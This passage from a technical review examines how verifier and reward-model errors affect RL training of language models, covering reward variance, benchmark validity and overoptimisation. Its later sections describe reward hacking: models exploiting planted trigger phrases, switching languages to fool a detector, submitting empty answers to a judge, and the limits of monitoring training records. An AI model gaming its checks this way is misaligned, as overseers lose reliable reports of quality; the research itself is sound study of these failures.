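Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping, which they argue can strengthen habits the model already has. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason by writing code, which works well on these problems. Plesner and colleagues show mathematically how an uninformative reward could have a systematic effect. With random rewards, the updates that raise and lower an output's probability cancel on average while that probability stays within the clipping limits. Beyond those limits they no longer cancel, which leaves a small net change.

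Other researchers blame contamination. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The Qwen model had almost certainly seen many of the problems before, so training of any kind might just have helped it recall the answers. On a new benchmark that it couldn't have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

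A third group argues that the bias from clipping is too small to explain the effect. They also found gains from random rewards in some models outside the Qwen family, which they attribute to the strength of the starting model. The studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, so they don't establish which explanation is right. Contamination seems the best explanation for the size of the gain on MATH-500, but it doesn't easily explain why models from other families sometimes improve.

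Whichever explanation is right, comparing a trained model with the untrained one can badly overstate what the verifier contributed. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, correct rewards raised the score only 7.7 points more than random ones did. With such a model and benchmark, a mediocre verifier would look almost as good as a perfect one, and a researcher might conclude that error detection hardly matters. The problem is widespread, since 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

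The best safeguard is a control run with random rewards, which have a J of zero. Rad and colleagues included one, and their model gained only 0.6 points. Lv and colleagues' model learned nothing when they reversed half of the rewards. Training alone is therefore unlikely to explain both groups' findings that a model can still learn from noisy verifiers. Yan and colleagues didn't report a random-reward run, but their weaker judges made the model worse, so training alone can't explain the gains with the stronger ones. Gains of one to three points, such as those from xVerify and TinyV, are harder to trust because they could easily change with a different model or a newer benchmark.

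## Training on reward models that score preferences

When a verifier supplies the rewards, the difference in reward between an accepted answer and a rejected one is always the same. With a reward model learned from preferences, that difference varies and can be very small, so the model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still have almost no effect on the generator.

### What pairwise accuracy leaves out

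Developers mostly judge these models by pairwise accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer gets the higher score. How much higher it scores doesn't affect the result. Suppose a generator is equally likely to give any of three answers to a prompt, with true values of 0, 0.5 and 1.

| | Worst answer | Middle answer | Best answer | Pairs ranked correctly | Variance of scores |
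|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | – | 0.17 |
| Model A | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 3 of 3 | 0.00007 |
| Model B | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 2 of 3 | 0.20 |

Model A is more accurate because Model B ranks the two worse answers in the wrong order. In its simplest form, reinforcement learning raises or lowers an answer's probability in proportion to the difference between its score and the average score. The best answer scores 0.01 above average with Model A and 0.63 above average with Model B. If each answer has its own adjustable parameter, the expected true value at first rises 45 times as fast with Model B. Model B's mistake does little harm because both of the worse answers lose probability to the best one.

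Pairwise accuracy also depends on whose answers are being compared. A reward model may distinguish good answers from bad ones on a benchmark but give nearly the same score to everything the generator being trained writes.

### Reward variance and the speed of learning

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) develop a theory of this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They define reward variance as the variance of the scores a reward model gives to the current generator's answers to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently drawn answers, so it measures how widely the model separates the answers the generator tends to write. Random errors in a verifier weaken the training signal in proportion to J, but low reward variance can weaken it even when the reward model makes no errors.

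The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is provably at least proportional to the average reward variance at the start of training, raised to the power −1/3. This holds for both the reward model's own scores and true quality. In the example, the minimum time is about 14 times as long with Model A as with Model B. The actual difference can be larger, because the theorem gives only a lower limit. Low variance also prevents learning from suddenly speeding up, because it makes the slope of the training objective small and keeps it from growing quickly.

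A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore train a generator arbitrarily slowly. A model that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly can still train a generator quickly if it gives one good answer a much higher score than all the others. With 1,000 possible answers, there are 499,500 pairs, and the model might correctly rank only the 999 that include the good answer. The generator learns to write that answer, so the order of the others doesn't matter.

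The same reward model can also work well for one generator and badly for another. A reward model that separates only a few answers from the rest gives little guidance to a generator that almost never writes those answers. These last results assume a simplified generator with a separate parameter for every possible answer, and all the proofs assume that updates are computed exactly rather than estimated from samples. Razin and colleagues also stress that accuracy isn't harmful in itself. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train generators quickly and others slowly.

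GRPO gives a different result because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores. In the example, Model A's advantages become −1.22, 0 and +1.22, and Model B's become −0.59, −0.82 and +1.41. True value now rises about 22% faster with Model A. When the answers are equally likely, the speed depends on the correlation between the scores and the true values, which is 1 for Model A and 0.82 for Model B. The overall size of the gaps between scores no longer matters.

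However, division enlarges noise as much as real differences. If trivial changes in wording also moved Model A's scores by 0.01, the generator would learn as much about wording as about quality. Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that multiplying all the rewards by a constant did not change their results, and reported that the theory's implications also hold in practice with GRPO. Normalisation probably helps most when a reward model's small differences are consistent.

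### Experiments with reward variance

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each answer's score with the average of the others but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They treated the scores of ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the truth. They trained five reward models on pairs of answers labelled by ArmoRM, varying the share of pairs that came from Pythia itself, and made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. They put all the reward models on a common overall scale, but some could still separate Pythia's answers more widely than others.

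| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the generator's answers (%) | Accuracy on answers from a standard dataset (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training pairs from the generator | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| 75% from the generator | 0.616 | 65.6 | 73.2 |
| 50% from the generator | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| 25% from the generator | 0.438 | 61.6 | 75.4 |
| None from the generator | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
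| True scores, compressed | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| True scores | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

The compressed model made no ranking errors, but training with it raised true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate models. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the imperfect models worked better than the true scores. With longer training, the gains from imperfect models levelled off sooner and could reverse.

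After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward, while accuracy on the generator's own answers had a correlation of −0.28. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. But these figures come from only six reward models, and the negative correlation is largely due to the compressed model, which the researchers built to be accurate and slow. Among the other five, variance and accuracy on the generator's answers rise together, so the experiment can't show which of them helped.

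The last column of the table shows that the model trained on none of the generator's answers was the most accurate of the five on the dataset but the least accurate on the generator's own answers. A developer who checked only the dataset would have picked this model. Razin and colleagues found that models with this pattern gave poor results and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the score rises without a matching rise in quality.

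High variance in a reward model's scores doesn't make up for inaccuracy. In a second experiment, researchers trained several Pythia and Llama generators with four public reward models. RM-Gemma-2B scored only 65.4 on RewardBench but had the highest variance for every generator. Training with it produced the largest rise in its own score, but not in true reward. Wide gaps between scores make a generator move quickly towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including outputs it overrates. The best reward model differed between generators and wasn't always the most accurate one.

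### Predicting the trained model from a benchmark

Training a generator with every candidate reward model takes a lot of compute, so developers would like a test that predicts the result with less. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the few comparisons judged by people. It used nine reward models to train copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The generator wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model labelled its highest-scoring answer as better and another, chosen at random, as worse. Each copy then learned from one reward model's pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one.

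Users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, cast 12,190 votes on the results. The table also gives each reward model's accuracy at picking a correct answer over a wrong one from the same generator, averaged over five benchmarks.

| Reward model | Accuracy on correctness (%) | Arena score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62 | 1209 |
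| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 60 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 64 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 61 | 1189 |
| None (untrained generator) | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 63 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 61 | 1172 |

Each Arena score is uncertain by about ten points either way. The best reward model raised the score by 38 points, equivalent to winning about 55% of votes against the untrained generator, and four of the nine brought no improvement. The correlation between accuracy on correctness and Arena score is about 0.6, but it falls to almost zero when the most and least accurate models are excluded. Small differences in accuracy were therefore of little use for predicting the Arena score.

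Among the measures that Frick and colleagues compared, accuracy on pairs of answers labelled by human voters best predicted the results of training. A reward model's ability to rank 20 well-known language models in the right order had almost no relation to those results. A reward model can rank language models correctly by their average scores while misjudging many individual answers, and training depends on its scores for individual answers.

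Scores on RewardBench correlated negatively with the Arena results. The researchers had picked popular reward models with high RewardBench scores, and a correlation can easily disappear or change sign within such a narrow range, so the result doesn't mean that a low RewardBench score is a good sign.

A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the outcome of training better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation as high as 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a generator can exploit any weak area during training. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) gives an extreme example of a weakness that an average can hide. After training on a narrow set of harmful examples, two reward models preferred harmful advice in 86% to 97% of new pairs, but their overall benchmark scores fell by less than 5.5 points. They still scored higher than an unmodified reward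 model from another family.

Using DPO probably made accuracy a better predictor. As used here, DPO depends only on which answer scored higher, not by how much, so the variance problem largely disappears. The reward model also labels the answers only once, before training, so it never scores the new kinds of answer that the generator learns to produce.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested best-of-N and reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard RLHF algorithm. They trained ten reward models on preference data with different proportions of the labels flipped. They then treated each model's scores in turn as the true reward and measured how much of the possible gain in that reward a generator achieved when it optimised one of the other nine. The correlation between RewardBench accuracy and the share of the gain achieved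 was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy sometimes gave quite different results.

Best-of-N results were easiest to predict from the reward model's accuracy on pairs of middling and poor answers, while PPO results were easiest to predict from its accuracy on pairs of very good and middling answers. This is probably because PPO moves the generator further, towards answers that score near the top, so the reward model's ranking of good answers matters more. Accuracy on mathematics predicted best-of-N results on mathematics fairly well (0.61) but hardly predicted PPO results there (0.15), perhaps because training on one kind of prompt affects the others.

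Testing a reward model on the generator's own answers helped less in Wen and colleagues' experiments than in Razin and colleagues'. It raised the rank correlation for PPO only from 0.61 to 0.65 and lowered it for best-of-N. But Wen and colleagues created their reward models by flipping labels at random, so the models differed mainly in how noisy they were. Razin and colleagues' models had learned from different generators' answers, so the source of the test answers was bound to matter more.

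All these tests treat one set of preferences as correct. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) instead tests whether a reward model can predict a particular user's preferences. The best model, Gemini-3-Flash, was less than 76% accurate in each of the three subject areas. A reward model that accurately predicts average preferences may therefore train a generator to give many users answers they like less.

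### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaces most of the original benchmark's pairs with sets of four answers, only one of which is right, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. Most prompts come from real conversations that earlier benchmarks had not used. They cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic. A sixth category, called Ties, has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer, with a larger gap between right and wrong answers than among the correct ones. Few other benchmark measures take the size of score differences into account.

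The benchmark is a good predictor of how well a reward model selects answers. When 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model, their benchmark scores had a 0.87 correlation with the results. Malik and colleagues chose this fairly weak generator because stronger ones got so many answers right that the choice of reward model made less difference.

They trained the same generator using PPO with each of 17 reward models, and the table shows seven of these runs. The last two columns average scores over different sets of tasks, so scores can be compared only within a column. Before training, the generator scored 54.1 on the tasks in the last column.

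| Reward model built from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tulu | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork and Tulu | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
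| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, with labels flipped | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score was the best of the 17 at selection but improved the trained generator by only 0.4 points. One that scored 23 points lower on the benchmark improved the generator by 6.1 points. Among reward models that shared the generator's lineage and had seen similar prompts, nine with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.7 all led to results between 59.5 and 60.7. The models trained on flipped labels did much worse, so accuracy mattered up to a point, but further accuracy brought no visible gain.

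A reward model's lineage here is the series of models it descends from. Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model but were trained differently afterward. Even this modest difference lowered scores by about four to six points. Using a reward model from the right lineage but trained only on Skywork's prompts lowered them by about two to three. The same pattern appeared on other benchmarks, including the original RewardBench.

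It is not clear why lineage matters so much. The Llama-based reward models were good at choosing among the Tulu generator's answers, so they could evidently rank the answers it gave before training. They may have scored those answers too close together, as the theory of reward variance allows, or they may have become less reliable as training changed the generator. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model's family, so the generator may have been rewarded partly for sounding like Llama. Only three of the runs crossed lineages, all with one generator, but the researchers repeated them with a weaker KL penalty and still found the gap. They advise developers to use the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to train one from their own generator's lineage.

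### The accuracy paradox

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that moderately accurate reward models train better generators than highly accurate ones. They used PPO to train three T5 models, all with less than a billion parameters, to write long answers to factual questions. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness. The researchers saved each reward model at many stages of its training, with accuracies of 49–69% for relevance, 64–77% for factuality and 44–70% for completeness, and compared the generators trained with these versions. On all three tasks, the best generator came from a reward model of moderate accuracy.

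The evidence that moderately accurate reward models train better generators than the most accurate one is weak. Other reward models, with accuracies of 70%, 78% and 71%, judged the results. They were hardly more accurate than the best models under test, so they could have missed improvements in a generator. Also, many versions have moderate accuracy and only one is the most accurate, so the best result would most likely come from a moderately accurate version even if accuracy made no difference.

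Chen and colleagues suggest that the most accurate reward models overfit, and that more varied rewards encourage generators to explore. But the reward model that produced the best generator gave more varied scores than the most accurate one on relevance and completeness, and less varied scores on factuality, so variance doesn't explain all three results. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) instead found, in tests of many reward models on a cleaned set of preference data, that better reward models led to better-aligned generators. The plateau in RewardBench 2 seems to describe the evidence better than a peak at moderate accuracy.

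### Checklist rewards

A reward with a lower benchmark score can also train a better generator because it measures something more relevant to the task. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), the large language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct turns each instruction into a list of weighted yes-or-no questions. For a request to translate a sentence into Spanish, the list asks whether the text is in Spanish and whether the translation is accurate and complete. The same model scores each response on every question from 0 to 100, and the system averages 25 such scores. If a short program can check a requirement, such as the presence of a certain word, its result counts too.

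The weighted total determines which of two answers is better. The system keeps only the 40% of pairs whose answers differ most on at least one question and uses them to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO. The researchers compared this with training on preferences from two specialised reward models, Skywork-27B and ArmoRM, and from the same 72-billion-parameter judge without a checklist.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Judge without checklist | ArmoRM | Skywork-27B | Checklist |
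|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.3 | 75.2 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 76.1 | 83.5 | 82.0 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench | 71.4 | 70.3 | 70.4 | 69.5 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 51.0 | 50.8 | 55.1 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 28.8 | 37.6 | 44.8 | 36.2 |

Only the checklist improved the generator on all five benchmarks. Yet the checklist scored lower than Skywork-27B on RewardBench, with 88.5% versus 98.1% for reasoning and 71.4% versus 93.0% for safety.

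The title is still an overstatement. IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench test whether an answer meets stated requirements, which is what a checklist measures. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval test general helpfulness, and Skywork-27B did better on both, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval. None of the five focuses on safety, where the checklist was weakest. So the result is better explained by RewardBench measuring a different mixture of errors from the ones that mattered for these tasks than by a worse error detector training a better generator.

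The comparison with the plain judge is more informative because the same model supplied the scores in both cases. When the judge had no checklist, training on its scores made the generator worse on every benchmark. In one example, the plain judge gave 100 both to a perfect Spanish translation and to a string of fragments in several languages, while the judge with a checklist gave them 95.2 and 0. Breaking the task into specific questions let the judge detect errors it had missed and separate answers that would otherwise have tied.

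### Overoptimisation

With long enough training, even a useful reward model can start to do harm. At first, true quality rises along with the reward model's score. Then true quality levels off and falls while the score keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton described this pattern, called overoptimisation, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large reward model as the truth and trained smaller ones to imitate it. For best-of-N, the gain in true reward closely followed the curve

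gain = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the new distribution of answers and the original one. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. True reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and then declines. Larger reward models, and those trained on more preference data, reached higher peaks.

Choosing the best of N answers gives a KL divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N, so its square root, d, is only about 1.4 for N = 16. Reinforcement learning has no such limit and can move a generator much further. This helps explain why benchmark accuracy predicts the results of selection better than the results of training, since a benchmark contains few of the unusual answers that a generator may write late in training.

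Wen and colleagues work out how accuracy should affect the outcome in the simplest case, where the score is the true reward plus independent noise and both follow a normal distribution. The share of a rise in the score that is real is then cos²(π × (1 − accuracy)), which is about a tenth at 60% accuracy, half at 75%, and about nine tenths at 90%.

In this simple case, true quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls. True quality can fall only if errors become more common or more serious as the score rises. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and then overrate answers that are far too long. Wen and colleagues saw both patterns in best-of-N. When they measured true reward with a model trained on clean labels, it hardly fell as they drew more answers. When they measured it with a model trained with 15% of labels flipped, it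 fell noticeably for nearly every other reward model, including some with similar accuracy, so accuracy alone doesn't determine when true reward starts to fall.

More accurate reward models do seem to improve the generators they train. Razin and colleagues found that with a more accurate reward model, the generator usually reached a given level of true reward while moving less far from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence. Accuracy may therefore matter more in long training runs than in short ones, where reward variance has a larger effect on progress. Developers commonly stop after a few passes through the data, partly to avoid the decline in true reward that can come with further training.

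The benefit of size is harder to see when reward models also differ in other ways. In the experiment by Frick and colleagues, the largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, led to the lowest Arena score, and the 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model did better than the 20-billion-parameter one. That experiment used DPO, so it provides little evidence of where the turning point lies in reinforcement learning. But Frick and colleagues also found overoptimisation without any training, as many reward models picked worse programs on MBPP-Plus when the number of candidates grew towards 32.

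Combining several reward models, or averaging their weights, can make the reward harder to exploit. According to *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), these methods improve robustness when the answers change during training but leave some exploitable errors, presumably because the combined models share some mistakes.

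## Checker errors that the trained model learns to exploit

The leaky unit tests in Zhang's experiment did little harm because training didn't make the wrong programs that passed them more common. Training can, however, make other wrongly accepted answers more common. Suppose a verifier for questions about sums of primes accepts any total within 1 of the correct answer. If a generator's only mistake is counting 1 as a prime, its total is 1 too high and the verifier accepts it. If the generator rarely does this, the verifier's false acceptance rate is low at first. But the mistake earns full reward, so training makes it more frequent, and the false acceptance rate rises even though the verifier stays the same.

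A generator can exploit a verifier's false acceptance if it can learn to reproduce the cause. Random errors can't grow this way, because the wrong answers that a verifier accepts by chance have nothing in common that the generator could learn to repeat.

### Equal accuracy, opposite results

Suppose a generator answers a hard question about primes 100 times. Two answers are correct, five are 1 too high, and 93 are further off. The tolerant verifier accepts the correct answers and the five that are 1 too high. A second verifier accepts the correct answers and, by chance, about five of the 98 wrong ones. Both verifiers have an accuracy of about 95% and a J of about 0.95.

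Now train the generator with each verifier, in the simple case where each of the three kinds of answer has its own adjustable parameter. With the random verifier, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns about 0.05 on average, so correct answers become steadily more common until nearly all are correct. With the tolerant verifier, training goes like this:

| Stage of training | Accepted (%) | Correct (%) | 1 too high (%) |
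|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Early | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| Middle | 63 | 7 | 56 |
| Late | 97 | 3 | 94 |

Correct answers become more common at first because they also earn the reward, but their share later falls towards zero. Answers that are 1 too high earn the same reward but were more common at the start, so they appear more often in each batch and the updates strengthen them more. If the generator had started with five correct answers and two that were 1 too high, the correct answers would have displaced the wrong ones and the same flaw would have done no lasting harm. Real shortcuts are often more common than correct answers at the start, since one shortcut can work on many questions, while the generator has to work out each correct answer separately.

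### Errors planted in a perfect verifier

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by planting errors in an otherwise perfect verifier. They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, with new questions at every step. The table shows the share of 500 further questions that the trained models answered correctly.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B (%) | OLMo3-7B (%) |
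|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors lowered performance by between 1.5 and 13.5 points, and the models learned to avoid the format that the verifier rejected. Exploitable false acceptances did much more damage. When the word "Certainly" triggered them, the models mostly put it in front of ordinary working. This did no direct harm, but once nearly every answer earned the reward, the models had nothing left to learn from, and their accuracy levelled off. When "python" was the trigger, the models started writing what looked like code,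 followed by made-up output, and lost the ability to do the sums.

Qwen's plateau at a final score of 64% may reflect only a modest gain in arithmetic. Before training, it was right 20.6% of the time under the sampling settings used in training, but 53.3% of the time with less random sampling.

To find out why some errors were worse than others, Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with 51 three-word phrases, each of which guaranteed acceptance in one run. They measured how often the untrained model used each phrase and the phrase's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that a perfect verifier would give to answers containing it. A negative value means that those answers are worse than average. Four of the phrases show the pattern:

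| Phrase that guaranteed acceptance | Initial frequency (%) | Conditional advantage | Correct after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "add the first" | 5.1 | +0.21 | 72 |
| "to the result" | 12.1 | +0.27 | 68 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9 | −0.14 | 89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8 | −0.13 | 2 |

Phrases that go with good answers spread along with them and lead to a plateau. Phrases that go with bad answers die out if they are rare and take over if they are common. "Reason step by" and "let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage, but "reason step by" was about twice as common and ruined the model, while "let me verify" had almost no effect. This fits the primes example, where the starting shares determine which kind of answer wins. It also means that a small difference in what a generator tends to write can determine whether a flaw matters. For instance, the "python" error did no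 harm to an instruction-tuned Qwen model that never wrote the word.

One experiment shows that detecting more errors doesn't always help. When a verifier accepted answers that were slightly too high or too low, the trained models' performance plateaued. The researchers then made it accept only the errors on one side, so it accepted fewer wrong answers at the start of training and none that it had previously rejected. The models trained with it did worse, especially OLMo, probably because the one-sided error pulled them towards overestimates or underestimates.

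However, detecting more of the exploitable errors helped a lot. When the verifier accepted "python" answers only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the result was close to that of a perfect verifier. A shortcut that works half the time receives less reward on average than a correct answer, so training favors correct answers if the generator can learn to solve the problems.

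Wrongful rejections did little harm by comparison. One verifier rejected every answer in English, which at first was almost every answer. Qwen got around it by switching to Chinese, and OLMo by adding repetitive English words that made the language detector misidentify the language. The models then improved.

The main results held across three random seeds, three training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model. However, they come from one arithmetic task with artificial errors, so they show that such collapses can happen but not how often they do in practice.

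### When reward rises and correctness falls

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* gives exact conditions for this kind of failure, assuming that the verifier accepts every correct answer. Let p be the share of answers that the verifier accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The share of all answers that are correct is then p(1 − q). If p rises from 50% to 60% while q rises from 20% to 40%, reward goes up but correct answers fall from 40% to 36%. In general, correctness falls when

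p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p).

The left side is the correctness lost as a larger share of the accepted answers is wrong, and the right side is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more answers.

A second condition determines when q grows. Let g, h and n be the directions in which changing the model's parameters most quickly raises the log-probability of correct answers, accepted wrong answers and rejected answers. Then q grows when

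(h − g)·(g − n) + q|h − g|² > 0.

The first term is positive if a change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours accepted wrong answers over correct ones. For example, learning to list small primes carefully might also make the generator more likely to include 1. The second term is never negative. It reflects how accepted wrong answers contribute more to each update as they become more common, so exploitation can reinforce itself. But the first term can be negative enough to reverse this growth.

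Simulations with a simple policy matched the theory. When 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start, reward and correctness rose together. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. The researchers also trained a small language model on the twelve-digit task in which the verifier checks only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending, so copying the hint earned the reward. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

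Developers can't reliably detect whether a model is exploiting checker errors from the training record alone, even if they log every answer, reward and update. The same verifier could accept only correct answers in one case and some wrong ones in another. Training uses only the verifier's verdicts, so it goes the same way in both cases and leaves the same record. Any alarm computed from that record must go off in both cases or in neither. For the same reason, no adjustment based only on the record, including a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, can be guaranteed to reduce accepted errors without also reducing correct answers.

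This limit applies to guarantees, so a monitor may still work on a particular task. A person who reads the answers also knows something about what the task requires, and that knowledge isn't in the verifier's verdicts.

### What audits add

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* uses audits to check whether accepted answers are correct, and makes the wrong answers they find less probable. It restricts this correction to directions that don't change how fast the acceptance rate is rising at that moment. Every accepted answer is either correct or wrong, so any probability the wrong ones lose goes to the correct ones.

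On the twelve-digit task, auditing every accepted answer raised final correctness from 2.2% to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter of them raised it to 95.2%. The second result is more useful, because a developer who could audit every accepted answer could use the audits as the reward.

The task favoured audits. It had one obvious exploit, the audit labels came from a perfect check, and the researchers had first trained the model on examples of which 30% were correct. The mathematical guarantee also assumes that the audits cover every wrong answer the model might exploit. In a large training run, a quarter of all accepted answers would be a huge number for people to check.

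### Model-based verifiers

Exploitable errors also arise without anyone planting them. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, combined a rule-based checker for mathematics with a small language-model judge that could overturn the checker's rejections. Fine-tuning the judge for accuracy raised its precision on the answers the checker had rejected from 68% to 73%, and its true acceptance rate on them from 49% to 62%.

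The table compares four verifiers. The first two columns of figures come from a fixed set of answers. The others give the best score Qwen2.5-7B reached in training. For the two mathematics training sets, DeepscaleR and Skywork-OR1, this score is an average over six mathematics benchmarks. For training on general science questions, it is the score on GPQA-Diamond.

| Judge added to the rule | Acceptance precision (%) | Correct answers accepted (%) | DeepscaleR (%) | Skywork-OR1 (%) | Science (%) |
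|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5 | 93.5 | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Original 1.5B judge | 98.6 | 96.8 | 57.3 | – | – |
| Fine-tuned 1.5B judge | 98.3 | 97.3 | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |
| general-verifier 1.5B | 99.4 | 98.7 | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |

The combined systems with the original and fine-tuned judges performed almost identically on the fixed answers but had very different effects in training. After about 450 updates on DeepscaleR, rewards from the fine-tuned judge suddenly rose, while GPT-4o's assessment of the generator's answers fell steeply and the generator's benchmark accuracy collapsed. Some judges can be led to accept effectively empty answers, and the generator had learned to submit them. The table understates the damage because it gives each run's best score, which came before the collapse.

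Fine-tuning doesn't always cause this. The general-verifier judge was also a fine-tuned model of the same size, and it improved on the rule in all three settings. The original judge was easy to fool in separate tests, but the generator never exploited it. Huang and colleagues suggest that the generator wasn't strong enough to find the weakness. If so, a judge that was safe with one generator may not be safe with a stronger one. Stronger generators also make ordinary errors that are harder to detect, which is a separate problem.

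### Process reward models as the reward

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) trained two generators using only rewards from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the process reward model that beat much larger judges at guiding step-by-step search in JETTS. The reward was the product of the model's scores for the individual steps. The 1.5-billion-parameter generator scored 31.2% on GSM8K and averaged 10.0% over six benchmarks, compared with 71.1% and 24.8% when a rule-based checker supplied the reward. The 7-billion-parameter generator lost only about one point on average, and the reason for the difference is unclear from the experiment.

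A feedback model can therefore be very useful for search but harmful in training, where overoptimisation occurs as it does with ordinary reward models. The small generator produced long, neatly numbered solutions that scored well but contained basic mistakes. On a set of hard problems, its solutions averaged 0.51 under the process reward model used in training but 0.03 under a different one.

Agents that act over many steps have the same problem. In one run in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), the process reward kept rising while the agent's success rate peaked and then fell. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a video-editing agent received a process reward as well as a reward for its final result. It ran out of space before finishing in 44.1% of attempts, compared with 0.3% when only the final result was rewarded, apparently because it kept repeating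 the intermediate actions that earned credit.

### Rubric judges

For open-ended questions, developers often base the reward on a rubric, a weighted checklist that a judge applies to each answer. The reward can be wrong because the judge credits criteria that the answer doesn't meet or because the rubric leaves out something important.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. On medical questions, the weak judge agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 83% of rubric criteria, and the strong judge on 92%. Every 25 updates, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the trained model had newly earned credit and counted those that all three panel models rejected.

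With the weak judge, this share of wrong new credit rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. The generator trained with the strong judge also did better on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. Its score reached 0.316 and was still rising when training ended. The generator trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 and then lost a quarter of its gain.

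Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, but the weak judge made about seven times as many. The generator didn't need to discover a strange trick to exploit the weak judge.

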